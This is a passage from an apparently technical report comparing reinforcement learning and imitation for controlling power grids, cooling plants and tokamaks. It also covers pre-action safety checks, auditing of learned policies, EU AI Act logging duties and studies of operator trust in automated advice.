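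A year later, Yokogawa said that the plant, by then owned by ENEOS Materials, had adopted the controller permanently and that it used about 40 per cent less steam than manual operation. These are company claims about one part of one plant. They suggest that a simulator-trained policy can improve on operators at a narrow task, but they don't show whether it would beat an autopilot trained on those operators' records. Finding out would require running both on the same column.

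### Cooling

Researchers have tested reinforcement learning in large cooling systems with and without a simulator. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (Meta, 2024) describes a controller that learned in a physics-based simulation of Meta's data centres and adjusted their air supply. Meta reported that the controller cut the supply fans' energy use by 20 per cent and water use by 4 per cent.

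In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind and Google trained a controller on operating data from the buildings themselves. In live tests at two sites, it used about 9 and 13 per cent less energy than the existing rule-based control. Meta's 20 per cent saving covers only the fans, so it isn't evidence that training in a simulator worked better.

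Neither controller was trained to imitate human operators, because the companies wanted to use less energy and copying current practice would mostly have kept energy use the same. In Google's own data centres, an earlier DeepMind system at first recommended settings, which operators carried out. By 2018, a later version was controlling the cooling directly, within limits set by the operators, who could switch it off at any time. Buildings warm up slowly enough that operators usually have time to do so.

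### Fusion

A tokamak confines a hot plasma with magnetic fields, and its controller must continually adjust the voltages on the magnetic coils. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained control policies in a simulator and ran them on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne without further training. The policies set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times per second, held the plasma in several shapes, and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once.

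No human could demonstrate control at that speed, so a policy could only have imitated existing control programs. The simulator was good enough for training because the physics of the magnetic fields is well understood. The researchers varied the less certain plasma properties during training and penalised the policy for entering states where they knew the simulator was unreliable.

Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, reported up to 65 per cent better shape accuracy in simulation and at least three times faster training on new tasks. They also tested the improved controllers on TCV. No comparably good simulator existed for tearing, an instability that can end a plasma abruptly, so Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, instead used a model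 trained on past experiments at the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. Their policy then steered real plasmas away from the instability. In October 2025, Google DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced plans to apply similar methods to SPARC, a tokamak under construction in Massachusetts.

### What favoured each method

Simulator-trained policies did best where the outcome depended mainly on physics. In driving, their typical failures involved other people, such as giving way to the wrong car, and half an hour of human driving reduced those failures more than it improved the overall success rate. In a grid, power flows follow known physics, but arrangements with neighbouring companies and maintenance crews are conventions that a simulator is unlikely to contain. Logs may therefore be most useful for teaching a simulator-trained policy how operators work with other people, if the logs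 record this.

Imitation needs logs that cover a broad range of situations. When Lu and colleagues trained on only the hardest 1 per cent of segments instead of all 6.4 million, the failure rate of behaviour cloning on the full test set rose from 4.35 to 6.85 per cent. The combined method's failure rate hardly changed, although it travelled less distance. Simulation can also prepare a policy for a place where no human demonstrations exist. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city through self-play on that city's map. A grid company could likewise train a policy for a new substation before its operators have any experience with it.

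The quality of the human experts also matters. Ordinary drivers rarely crash, so copying them well is already a demanding goal, and professional racing drivers' laps helped simulated cars go faster. Existing practice left more room for improvement in cooling and, if Yokogawa's figures are right, in distillation, so training with a reward could improve results more than copying demonstrations.

A failure in a simulator does no harm, but the policy must eventually be tried on the real system. The first real tests took place where a failure would be tolerable: an experimental tokamak, one section of a plant, and cooling systems with a conventional controller to fall back on. A transmission grid has few such places because a bad switching action can affect millions of customers before anyone can reverse it.

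## Checking an action before it is carried out

A grid company can test each action just before carrying it out, and this check is still necessary with either training method. Behaviour cloning reduces average error and reinforcement learning increases average reward, so either can leave a few grid states in which the policy's preferred action causes a blackout. Model-free reinforcement learning has no safety guarantee, and Schoellig and colleagues list an approximation error for imitation, which a safety margin or a correction to the output must compensate for.

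The usual checks need only the current state and the proposed action, so engineers can use them with either kind of policy. But the checks don't protect both kinds equally well.

### Simulating the proposed action

The simplest check simulates the action in a load-flow program, using forecast generation and demand for the next step, and computes the loading of every line. A rule then determines whether the action goes ahead, and small differences between rules matter.

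De Jong and colleagues cancel an action only if it would raise the highest loading to a value above 1, so an action that raises it from 0.80 to 0.98 passes. The coupling at Landesbergen in 2006 might have passed too. The line's thermal limit was 2,000 amperes, and adding the coupling's 67 amperes to the 1,795 that set off the alarm gives a loading of 0.93, though the current may have been higher by the time the operators acted. A rule against any increase in the highest loading would have stopped the coupling if this line was the most heavily loaded.

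In *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, the program goes down the policy's ranking and carries out the first action that brings the highest loading below 0.90. If no action does, it leaves the grid alone. Suppose a line is at 1.10 and the best available action would bring it to 0.95. The rule used by de Jong and colleagues allows that action, but the 0.90 limit rules it out, and in Grid2Op the line disconnects after three steps of overload.

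Both rules assume that the measurements, the forecast and the simulator are right. They also assume that only the steady flows after the switching matter, because a load-flow calculation leaves out the oscillations of the first few seconds. The check has to come before the action, since there may be no time to correct a mistake. UCTE recorded the coupling at Landesbergen at 22:10:11 and the loss of the line two seconds later.

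### Simulating the next outage

Before switching off the double line over the Ems that evening, E.ON Netz ran a load-flow calculation that showed no violated limits, but it skipped the N-1 calculation. A program can run the N-1 calculation for every proposed action by repeating the simulation with each line removed in turn.

The loadings in this example are invented. The busiest line is at 0.97, and the policy ranks split A first and split B second. The table gives the highest loading on any line in each case.

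| Action | Grid intact | Line 1 lost | Line 2 lost | Line 3 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split A | 0.82 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 0.88 |
| Split B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Do nothing | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.99 |

Split A passes the simple check because it lowers the highest loading to 0.82. But if line 2 then failed, the loading on another line would rise to 1.07, so the program rejects A and tries B. Split B relieves the grid less now, but no single outage would push any line above 0.96, so the program carries it out. If line 2 had been missing from the list of outages, the program would have chosen A.

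*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* leaves one line out of the check, a line whose loss always starts a cascade within three steps. If it were included, every action would fail, and the check wouldn't separate good actions from bad ones. With the line omitted, an action can pass even though the grid isn't N-1 secure.

To save time, the program in that paper simulates outages only for the policy's ten highest-ranked actions, which takes roughly 1,850 load-flow calculations instead of about 380,000. The program then picks the action with the lowest loading after the worst outage. If all ten would leave an overload after some outage, it compares them on the intact grid instead, so the outage check stops influencing the choice when the grid is most fragile. Operators would want at least a warning when this happens.

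Rejecting every action that fails under an outage can also be too strict. Under the European guideline, a grid company may rely on a remedy it can carry out after the failure. Split A would be acceptable if operators had a quick way to reduce the 1.07, but the program would have to simulate that remedy too.

An outage check can only simulate the loss of equipment that is in the grid model. *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid companies, describes a case where a critical element was missing. At the Croatian substation Ernestinovo, a coupler carrying a very high current joined two busbars. The Croatian grid company's model merged the busbars into a single point, so the automatic security analysis couldn't simulate the loss of the coupler. The coupler tripped at 14:04:25, other equipment followed, and the European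 grid split in two.

Grid2Op has a similar gap. In de Jong and colleagues' experiments, all the elements of an unsplit substation sit on the same busbar, so there is no coupler current to check. Neither a policy nor a check built on that simulator would have detected the danger at Ernestinovo.

### Ruling actions out in advance

Some actions, such as closing a breaker while a crew is working on the line, are unacceptable whatever the power flows are. Masking sets the probabilities of these actions to zero and rescales the others before the policy chooses. If the policy gives splits A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the mask removes A, then B gets 0.6 and C gets 0.4.

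A mask can also enforce part of N-1 security. The rule requiring two lines on every busbar does this, and *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) similarly excludes every arrangement that leaves a generator or load on a single line. Such rules don't prevent overloads, though, because the lines that remain after an outage may not have enough capacity to carry the power.

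A policy that decides on each element of a substation separately may produce an invalid arrangement. De Jong and colleagues replaced such outputs with the nearest valid action, which raised accuracy on their validation data from 76.2 to 78.6 per cent.

Masking needs almost no computing, but it works only for rules that someone has written down and kept up to date. A mask that is too broad also removes good actions, and the harm is easy to miss because nobody sees those actions. For example, a fault in Grid2Op blocked all reconfigurations next to a disconnected line and went unnoticed in earlier published results.

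### Safety filters

A safety filter changes the policy's action as little as necessary to keep the system in a safe set. Every state in this set must be within the limits and must allow some action that keeps the system in the set. The second requirement excludes states such as a car one metre from a wall and moving towards it at 100 kilometres per hour, which has not yet crashed but can no longer avoid crashing.

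A control barrier function h describes the safe set. Its value h(x) is zero or more for states x in the set and negative outside it. If x′ is the state that the model predicts after an action, the filter accepts the action only if

h(x′) ≥ (1 − λ)h(x)

where λ is a number above 0 and at most 1. When h(x) isn't negative, the right-hand side isn't either, so the next state is also in the set. The constant λ limits how much of the remaining margin a single step may use. If the policy's action fails the condition, the filter replaces it with the closest action that passes.

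In an invented case with one line and one generator, the line loading x is 0.90 and the limit is 1, so h(x) = 1 − x = 0.10. Each extra megawatt from the generator raises the loading by 0.001, and λ is 0.2. The policy outputs an increase of 60 megawatts, which would bring the loading to 0.96 and h to 0.04. The condition requires h to be at least 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the loading may rise only to 0.92, and the filter cuts the increase to 20 megawatts. If the policy outputs another increase in the next step, the filter allows at most 16 megawatts. Repeated increases can bring the loading close to 1 but never above it.

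This holds only if the model predicts the loading correctly. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) describes a stricter condition with a margin m for model error, h(x′) − m ≥ (1 − λ)h(x). If m is 0.03, the loading may be at most 0.89 after the action, so the filter changes the increase of 60 megawatts to a cut of 10 megawatts. The system stays in the safe set as long as the real h is never more than 0.03 below the predicted one. Engineers therefore have to know how wrong their model can be before they choose the margin.

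The example also assumes that the generator can always respond in time. If a neighbouring line trips and the loading jumps by 0.15, the line is overloaded before the filter can act. A safe set for a grid would have to exclude states in which one failure can cause such an overload, and identifying those states again requires the outage calculations.

A valid barrier function is hard to find for nonlinear systems. Schoellig and colleagues explain that the computation needed to find the largest possible safe set grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which makes it infeasible for a large grid. Predictive safety filters avoid this computation by planning ahead. They accept an action only if a backup plan can lead from the next state to a smaller set already known to be safe. A simpler version, model predictive shielding, simulates a fixed backup policy. On a grid, the backup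 policy could return every substation to its normal arrangement. The program would simulate a proposed split followed by the return, including the cooldown, and reject the split if a line overloaded at any point.

According to *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (2026), researchers use safety filters around controllers trained by reinforcement learning or imitation. The filter leaves the policy's action unchanged if that action meets the safety condition. A filter that makes the right choice at each step can still disrupt a longer plan. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows simulated systems that stayed safe but got stuck at the edge of an obstacle and never reached their goal. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb and Spiller (2026) found that making the smallest correction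 now may require larger ones later. Their filter, which accounts for later corrections, halved the total amount of correction in a simulated collision-avoidance task.

Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, report a less favourable result. They used PPO to train a policy to keep delivery drones at least 100 metres apart by slowing down, holding speed or accelerating, and then distorted the satellite positioning data it received. Because there were only three actions, the filter could test them all and choose, from those that passed, the one closest to the policy's. The filter made almost no difference to the number of near collisions. In its most cautious setting, it overrode nearly every action when the distortion was mild, without improving safety. When it gave a lot of weight to closing speed, it did worse than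 no filter.

Zongo and Wei argue that the filter, which checked only one step ahead, interrupted manoeuvres that the policy had learned to carry out over several steps. They had more success changing the policy's input to the most dangerous traffic consistent with the distorted positions. Near collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per simulated episode, averaged over the levels of distortion, although they rose from 0.02 to 0.08 when the positions were accurate. This method depends on the policy reacting well, so it provides no separate guarantee. The filter has a formal guarantee, but near collisions continued, so the tests evidently didn't meet the guarantee's conditions.

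A one-step check could cause the same problem on a grid. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to raise the loading now to make the evening safer, and a rule against any increase would block that first action. The check would reduce the performance of a policy that imitates a greedy expert much less, because the expert chose its actions by their effect on the next step.

### When no action passes

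Every check needs a fallback for when it rejects all the proposed actions. Doing nothing is a sensible default on a grid that is within its limits, because most switching is unnecessary. On an overloaded grid, doing nothing lets the overload continue until a line trips, which is why never acting did so badly in the experiments of de Jong and colleagues. The program should therefore simulate doing nothing along with the other options. In the invented example above, doing nothing would have left the grid exposed to the loss of line 1 or line 2.

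The better fallback in those experiments was a rule-based expert, which searches all the actions and can find one that the policy ranked too low. The expert can still fail if no single topology action is enough, or if the search takes too long on a large grid. Some filters, such as Zongo and Wei's, instead take the action that breaks the condition by the least.

Operators of a real grid have options besides switching. According to UCTE, German operators in 2006 had to work through the remedies from the cheapest to the most drastic, skipping ahead only if time was too short. A rule-based fallback could follow the same order, but it would have to start early enough for power stations to respond.

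### Errors shared by training and checking

A simulation check has the same errors as the simulator behind it. If engineers also trained the policy in that simulator, the check is least reliable on the actions where the policy is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the simulator puts the highest loading after a certain split at 0.93 when the true value is 1.03, an overload. Training in the simulator favours such a split, and the check then approves it because of the same error.

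Suppose a policy that imitates operators makes 100 bad choices a year, and the simulator correctly shows that 95 of them are bad. The check stops those 95 and misses five. A second policy, trained in the simulator, avoids 90 of the 95 visible mistakes but none of the five hidden ones, so it makes ten bad choices, and the check stops five. The check prevents 95 per cent of the first policy's mistakes but only half of the second's. Both policies end up with five, although the second made only a tenth as many before the check. The second would end up with more than five if the reality gap also drew it towards actions that the simulator overrates.

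The imitator's advantage depends on where its mistakes come from. A mistake made because a state is unfamiliar has little to do with the simulator. A mistake copied from an operator may be more closely tied to it, because operators often test their actions in a simulation tool first, so the logged mistakes will include many that the tool missed. Nearly all the imitators in grid research copy an algorithmic expert instead, and these policies are not independent of the simulator.

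In the Grid2Op experiments, the program that checks the action also stands in for the real grid, so the check can be wrong about the forecast but not about the physics. The measured gains from verification therefore don't show how well a check works when its physics is wrong. A grid company could make its check more independent by using a different grid model from the one used in training, with the actual protection settings and couplers.

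A check can still help when its model is wrong. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports tests with less friction than the models assumed. On 16 obstacle layouts, the planner alone was unsafe on three when friction was moderately lower and on seven when it was lower still. With the filter, these numbers fell to zero and one. The sample is small, and the difference at the lowest friction was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

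Past accuracy also doesn't show that a model is safe to rely on. *Physical AI* warns that small tracking errors don't prove a model valid. At Ernestinovo, the current through the coupler was close to the forecast at 13:30, and the simulations showed no further overload. After 14:00 the current rose above the forecast, and the coupler tripped before the operators could carry out any of the remedies they were discussing.

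## Auditing a learned policy

In 2006, the operators at E.ON Netz coupled the busbars because they expected this to relieve the line. If a neural network had recommended the coupling, investigators could not have asked it for a reason. They would have needed an audit, which establishes what engineers trained the policy to do, what it does in practice and why it took a particular action. A grid company would want the same answers before putting a policy into use. The checks on individual actions don't provide them, because a check can stop a bad action without showing why the policy proposed it.

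### What each method leaves to inspect

| | Imitation of operators | Imitation of a program | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written aim | None, apart from the rules for selecting demonstrations | The program's code | The reward |
| Training material | The log | The program's decisions in simulated states | The simulator version and scenarios |
| Comparison for a disputed action | What operators did in similar states | What the program does in the same state | The simulated results of that action and its alternatives |

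Reinforcement learning leaves a clearer record of the policy's aim than imitation does. The reward is a formula, so an auditor can calculate which outcomes it rewards without running the policy, and may find, for example, that a less secure grid scores higher. An operator log contains thousands of decisions but not their purpose. The auditor also needs the rules used to turn the log into demonstrations. Donnot and colleagues' rules can miss preventive switching, so someone who inspected the French archive without knowing this would overestimate how much preventive switching was in a policy's training data.

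For a single disputed action, the log is more useful than a simulator because it records what people did in similar conditions and how the real grid responded, not just how a simulated grid would respond. To reproduce training done in a simulator, the company also needs the version it used, since a software fix like the one in Grid2Op can change a policy's results.

Neither kind of record makes a neural network readable. The PPO policy in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* is small, with two hidden layers of 256 units and 219 possible actions, but it has more than 120,000 weights, not counting the input layer. An engineer can't learn why the policy split a substation by reading those weights.

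### Agreement with the expert

How often an imitation policy agrees with the operators tells an engineer little about how well it runs a grid, although people often call imitation easier to audit because agreement is easy to measure. In the same paper, the researchers trained two simpler models to imitate the PPO policy, an algorithm, rather than human operators. One model chose the PPO policy's preferred action in 78.3 per cent of test states and the other in 63.3 per cent. Despite this difference, both completed 59 of 100 three-week scenarios, while the PPO policy completed 37.

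High agreement can also hide a fault, because a faithful copy includes the operators' bad habits. An auditor can check both the agreements and the disagreements by simulating the actions. Suppose a policy agrees with the log in 760 of 1,000 states. In 230 of the other 240, the two actions give nearly the same line loadings. In seven the policy's action is better, and in three it causes an overload. Those three need an explanation. The auditor then simulates the 760 shared actions with each line out in turn and finds five that leave the grid insecure, although the agreement score counted them as successes.

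This procedure needs a simulator, so the auditor still has to trust one even if the policy was learned by imitation. Imitation's advantage is that the operators who made the logged decisions may still work at the company, in which case the auditor can ask them about the five cases.

### Looking for a precedent

When a policy recommends an unfamiliar split, a program can search the log for similar situations. It turns each grid state into a list of numbers, scales them so that megawatts and switch positions are comparable, and finds the recorded states closest to the present one. The auditor then sees what operators did each time and what happened next.

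De Jong and colleagues' results suggest that comparing a recommendation with the expert's actions in similar states could help identify doubtful recommendations. Their imitator was right far more often when the expert had chosen the same action in the most similar state. A recommendation therefore deserves a closer look if the expert chose several different actions in the most similar states.

However, a precedent doesn't show why the policy chose an action. The network doesn't look up the earlier case, and it may have responded to the time of day instead of the overload that the two cases share. The search for precedents also depends on the measure of distance. Two states can match on 300 measurements and differ in one breaker, and that breaker may determine whether a split cuts off a town.

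The same search works for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Its simulated runs provide plenty of similar cases, but not evidence of how the real grid behaves. Searching the operators' log instead may turn up nothing, but then the auditor at least learns that the action is new. Grid studies have hardly tested any of this. The closest system may be Grid2Onto. *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a recommender that uses a semantic model of the grid to display an agent's proposals and help select among them.

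### Replacing the network with a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a line's loading exceeds 0.9, that ends in an action. A person can read a small tree, but good trees are hard to train directly by reinforcement learning. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama therefore trained a network first and then a tree to imitate it (*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, 2018). Their method, VIPER, works like DAgger, with the network as the expert and the tree as the learner.

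VIPER also gives each state a weight,

V(s) − min over a of Q(s,a)

which is the return the network expects minus the return after the worst possible action. Suppose three actions have returns of 60, 59 and 58 in one state, and 60, 55 and 10 in another. The weights are 2 and 50, so the program samples the second state 25 times as often when it trains the tree. A small tree can contain only a few tests, and this directs them to the states where a mistake is expensive. In the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes for a perfect score, while ordinary DAgger needed 7,967.

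Small trees also make proofs practical. For a simplified Pong, in which the paddle plays against a wall, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that played perfectly in tests. A solver, a program that searches for cases that break a stated rule, found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues added a test at the top of the tree for this case, and the solver then proved that the corrected tree never loses. Each solver run took less than five seconds. The original network didn't make this mistake, but the researchers had no way of knowing whether it made others.

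The proof required the exact rules of the simplified game. Bastani and colleagues could not prove the same thing for the Atari version because they had no model of how it responds. A proof also covers only the property that someone thought to state. When balancing a pole on a cart, a tree and its network both scored perfectly, but neither was stable in the mathematical sense, since the reward only required the pole to stay up.

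One useful test measures how far the inputs can change before the policy's action changes, and it needs no model of the system. On a grid, it would show how large a measurement error could be without changing the recommendation. The test took under three seconds per state for the Pong tree. For a neural network, a verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds on each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

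Of the two imitators in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, the decision tree for the 14-substation grid agreed more closely with the PPO policy it imitated. The researchers recorded the policy's actions whenever a line loading exceeded 0.85 and trained a tree with 100 leaves on them. The tree first tests which busbar a particular element is on. One leaf covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and prescribes a single reconfiguration of substation 8. An engineer could go through all 100 leaves and remove any action that the company forbids.

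But this tree doesn't explain the network. The researchers shuffled the values of each input to see how much each model depended on it. The network depended most on the loading of one line, and the tree on busbar positions, so the two use different information even though they usually choose the same action. An auditor who approves the tree has therefore not approved the network, and the company would have to use the tree itself. The paper warns that rules based on busbar positions may fail when the same topology occurs with different power flows. In one scenario the tree briefly let a line loading rise above 1.2, and the researchers did not formally verify the tree. They suggest that it outlasted the network partly because the network still chose its actions with some randomness, so the gain may have little to do with trees.

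Larger problems may need trees too large for a person to read. VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a program can always list the tests behind an action, but a person can't work through a deep tree unaided. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. A grid company could also train a tree directly on its operators' log, though a small tree might miss much of what the operators do.

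### Sorting failures

An auditor can learn what a policy does by collecting its failures and looking for patterns. Lehna and colleagues ran three agents on the 118-substation grid: the Senior, TopoAgent, and one that never acts. Each agent ran 1,662 one-week scenarios ten times with different random seeds. They compared the grid just before each failure with the grid at the start of the week, and used a clustering program to sort the 39,635 failures into five groups.

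| Main feature before the failure | No action | Senior | TopoAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topology | 10% | 61% | 58% |
| Lower consumption | 26% | 19% | 22% |
| Disconnected lines | 56% | 12% | 12% |
| Higher flows on lines | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Higher generation | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Failures in 16,620 runs | 16,474 | 11,695 | 11,466 |

The two learned agents failed less often and in a different way, typically with a changed topology. In the changed-topology group, an average of 5.5 substations were away from their starting arrangement, and the highest line loading just before the failure averaged only 1.03, compared with 1.43 in the disconnected-lines group. An operator watching line loadings would thus have had less warning of the learned agents' typical failure. The groups don't establish causes, because an agent that switches substations will have a changed topology when it fails, whether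 or not the switching caused the failure.

The analysis also found a fault in the test. In 4,057 cases, about a tenth of the total, the opponent disconnected one particular line, and a cascade followed within three steps whatever the agent did. An auditor who looked only at the overall failure rate would have blamed the agents for these cases.

Lehna and colleagues then trained models to predict failures. The best one correctly classified states as failing or surviving 87 per cent of the time, including on scenarios from a separate competition set. But it classified 38 per cent of the states 25 minutes before a failure as safe. Half of the test states came from failing runs, a far higher share than in normal operation. If only one heavily loaded state in 100 led to a failure, and the model was right 87 per cent of the time for both kinds of state, about 94 per cent of its alarms would be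 false. The model would still help an auditor choose which simulated runs to examine.

### Estimating a policy's value from old logs

All of these simulated tests have the reality gap. Off-policy evaluation avoids the simulator by estimating from the operators' log how well a different policy would have done. The standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

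V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Π π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_b(aₜ|sₜ)

Here n is the number of runs, Gᵢ is the total reward of run i, π is the new policy and π_b is the operators' policy. The product covers every step of run i.

Suppose operators make one decision each morning, between split A, which always returns 50, and split B, which always returns 60. They choose A with probability 0.9, while the new policy chooses B with probability 0.9, so the new policy's true value is 59. Each recorded A has a weight of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, and each recorded B has a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The estimate from 100 mornings therefore depends heavily on how many times the operators happened to choose B.

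| Mornings with split B | Estimate with the operators' true probabilities | Estimate with frequencies from the log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.3 | 59 |
| 10 | 59 | 59 |
| 15 | 85.7 | 59 |

About one log in eight has five or fewer Bs, or 15 or more, and the estimate is then far outside the possible range of 50 to 60. The last column shows a correction studied by Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*. It replaces the operators' true probabilities with ones calculated from the same log, which often makes the estimate more accurate. It works perfectly here because all the mornings are alike. On a real grid hardly any state occurs twice, so a model has to supply the probabilities, and it will get some of them wrong if the log omits the telephone calls that influenced the operators.

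Longer runs make the problem much worse because the weights multiply. With ten such decisions in a run, the new policy chooses B every time in 35 per cent of runs. Operators would do so once in ten billion runs, and that run would have a weight of about 3.5 billion. No log will contain such a run, so the estimate leaves out about a third of the new policy's runs. If the policy always takes an action that operators never took, every weight is zero, so the estimate is zero regardless of how the action affects the grid.

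Several methods reduce the variance. One multiplies each reward by the weights of only the decisions made up to that point (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (Bossens, 2022) leaves certain states out of the product of weights, which improved accuracy in four test problems. On a grid, these could be the quiet hours. None of these methods can supply the result of an action that isn't in the log.

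This favours imitation, but the advantage is limited. If a policy matches the operators exactly, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the operators' own average. Logs can therefore provide evidence for a policy that makes small changes to current practice, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning to find new remedies needs evidence from a simulator or a cautious trial.

### Documentation and logs under European law

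The European Union's AI Act requires documentation and logs for high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. Whether a policy counts as a safety component depends on its purpose, not on how engineers trained it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that a safety component is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. It excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or performance optimisation.

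It isn't clear whether a topology policy counts as high-risk. In draft examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, a tool that warns the control room of a likely outage is not high-risk, because it only adds to the operator's options. But a tool that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, even though a person still makes the decision. A policy that switches substations by itself to prevent overloads would be harder to exclude than one that only makes recommendations. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), adds that under the draft guidelines, a system is high-risk only if the company using it is also a designated critical entity. The duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027.

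The provider of a high-risk system must write the technical documentation before the system enters use and keep it up to date. The required contents, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, include the development steps, the main design choices and their assumptions, and what the system is designed to optimise for. For reinforcement learning, this is the reward. Imitation training maximises the probability of the recorded actions, but an auditor learns very little from that without the rules used to select the recordings. The documentation must also cover the training data and the tests, according to appliedAI Institute's *Technical Documentation*.

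High-risk systems must also be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system in operation. The article lists minimum contents only for one category of biometric systems, so a grid company has to decide what to record. To reconstruct a switching decision, it would need at least the measurements and forecasts the policy received, the version of the policy, the ranked actions and the result of each check.

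Even that may not be enough when a person makes the final decision. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss failures in how people and the system divide the work. In a control room, such logs would not show whether the operator saw the recommendation, simulated it, changed it or rejected it, or why. A company that recorded this for its audits would also collect better demonstrations for training its next policy.

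## What makes operators trust or reject a policy

Even when an audit finds a policy sound, the operator on shift decides whether to follow its advice. The policy brings no benefit if operators reject its good recommendations, and they may do worse than without it if they accept bad ones.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A widely used definition by Lee and See (2004) describes trust as a person's attitude that an agent, such as a machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting a recommendation, while trustworthiness is how dependably the policy's recommendations work. The three do not always match. For example, an operator who distrusts a policy may still accept its advice because there is no time to look for an alternative.

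*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017), a thesis on air traffic control, describes two problems that arise when people's trust in a system doesn't match its reliability. People who trust a useful system too little leave it unused (disuse), and people who trust a system too much accept its output blindly (misuse). Automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than it deserves, leads to misuse. *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) also describes how people who work with a machine can become complacent and over-reliant, or unduly diffident.

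An acceptance rate doesn't measure calibration. Suppose ten of a policy's 100 recommendations are bad. One operator rejects ten at random, so he rejects about nine good ones and accepts about nine bad ones. Another rejects exactly the ten bad ones. Both accept 90 per cent, but only the second operator's reliance is well calibrated. Researchers can tell the two apart only if some of the advice is wrong and they know which.

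Trust also changes with experience. Westin distinguishes a fairly stable tendency to use or avoid automation from the trust that people build and keep revising as they watch a particular system work. When a company introduces a policy, operators may avoid it because they don't yet trust it, and so miss the experience that could build their trust.

### The argument for familiar actions

A policy that acts as operators do might avoid this difficulty. Donnot and colleagues expected dispatchers to accept recommendations more readily because they would be based on what dispatchers had done before, but they didn't test this. They also pointed out that dispatchers could check the recommendations with the tools they already use, but dispatchers could do the same with a policy trained in a simulator.

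"What dispatchers have done before" can also mean either what the whole control room has done or what one dispatcher has done. A model trained on the whole room's log learns everyone's habits, so a dispatcher will often receive a colleague's solution instead of their own. Air traffic control provides the closest evidence on whether this matters.

### Replaying controllers' own solutions

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by changing their headings, speeds or altitudes. Several solutions often work, as on a power grid. Hilburn, Westin and Borst use the term strategic conformance for how closely a system's apparent way of solving problems matches its user's.

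They tested its effect on 16 controllers from Shannon in Ireland, including three trainees finishing their on-the-job training. In the first week, the controllers resolved conflicts by hand in a simulator running at four times normal speed. Each scenario lasted two minutes and contained one planned conflict between two aircraft. The researchers used rotated versions of the same scenarios, with renamed entry and exit points, so the controllers wouldn't recognise them.

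Two weeks later, the same controllers received advisories that seemed to come from an automated system, and had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one. Half of the advisories were actually replays of the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's different but workable solutions.

| Result | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Advisories accepted | 192 of 256 (75.0%) | 145 of 256 (56.6%) |
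| Agreement rating (standardised) | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Average response time | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |

All three differences were statistically significant. Familiarity made advice more acceptable even though the controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own solutions.

The amount of traffic mattered almost as much. The controllers accepted 74.6 per cent of advisories in busy scenarios and 57.0 per cent in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they didn't fully evaluate the advice. Familiarity also seemed to affect their agreement ratings less in busy scenarios, though this interaction was not statistically significant. If grid operators behave similarly, they will accept more recommendations in an emergency, even if the policy is no more reliable than usual.

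The experiment didn't measure calibration. The researchers told the controllers that every advisory would resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, so a controller who rejected one was expressing a preference rather than catching an error.

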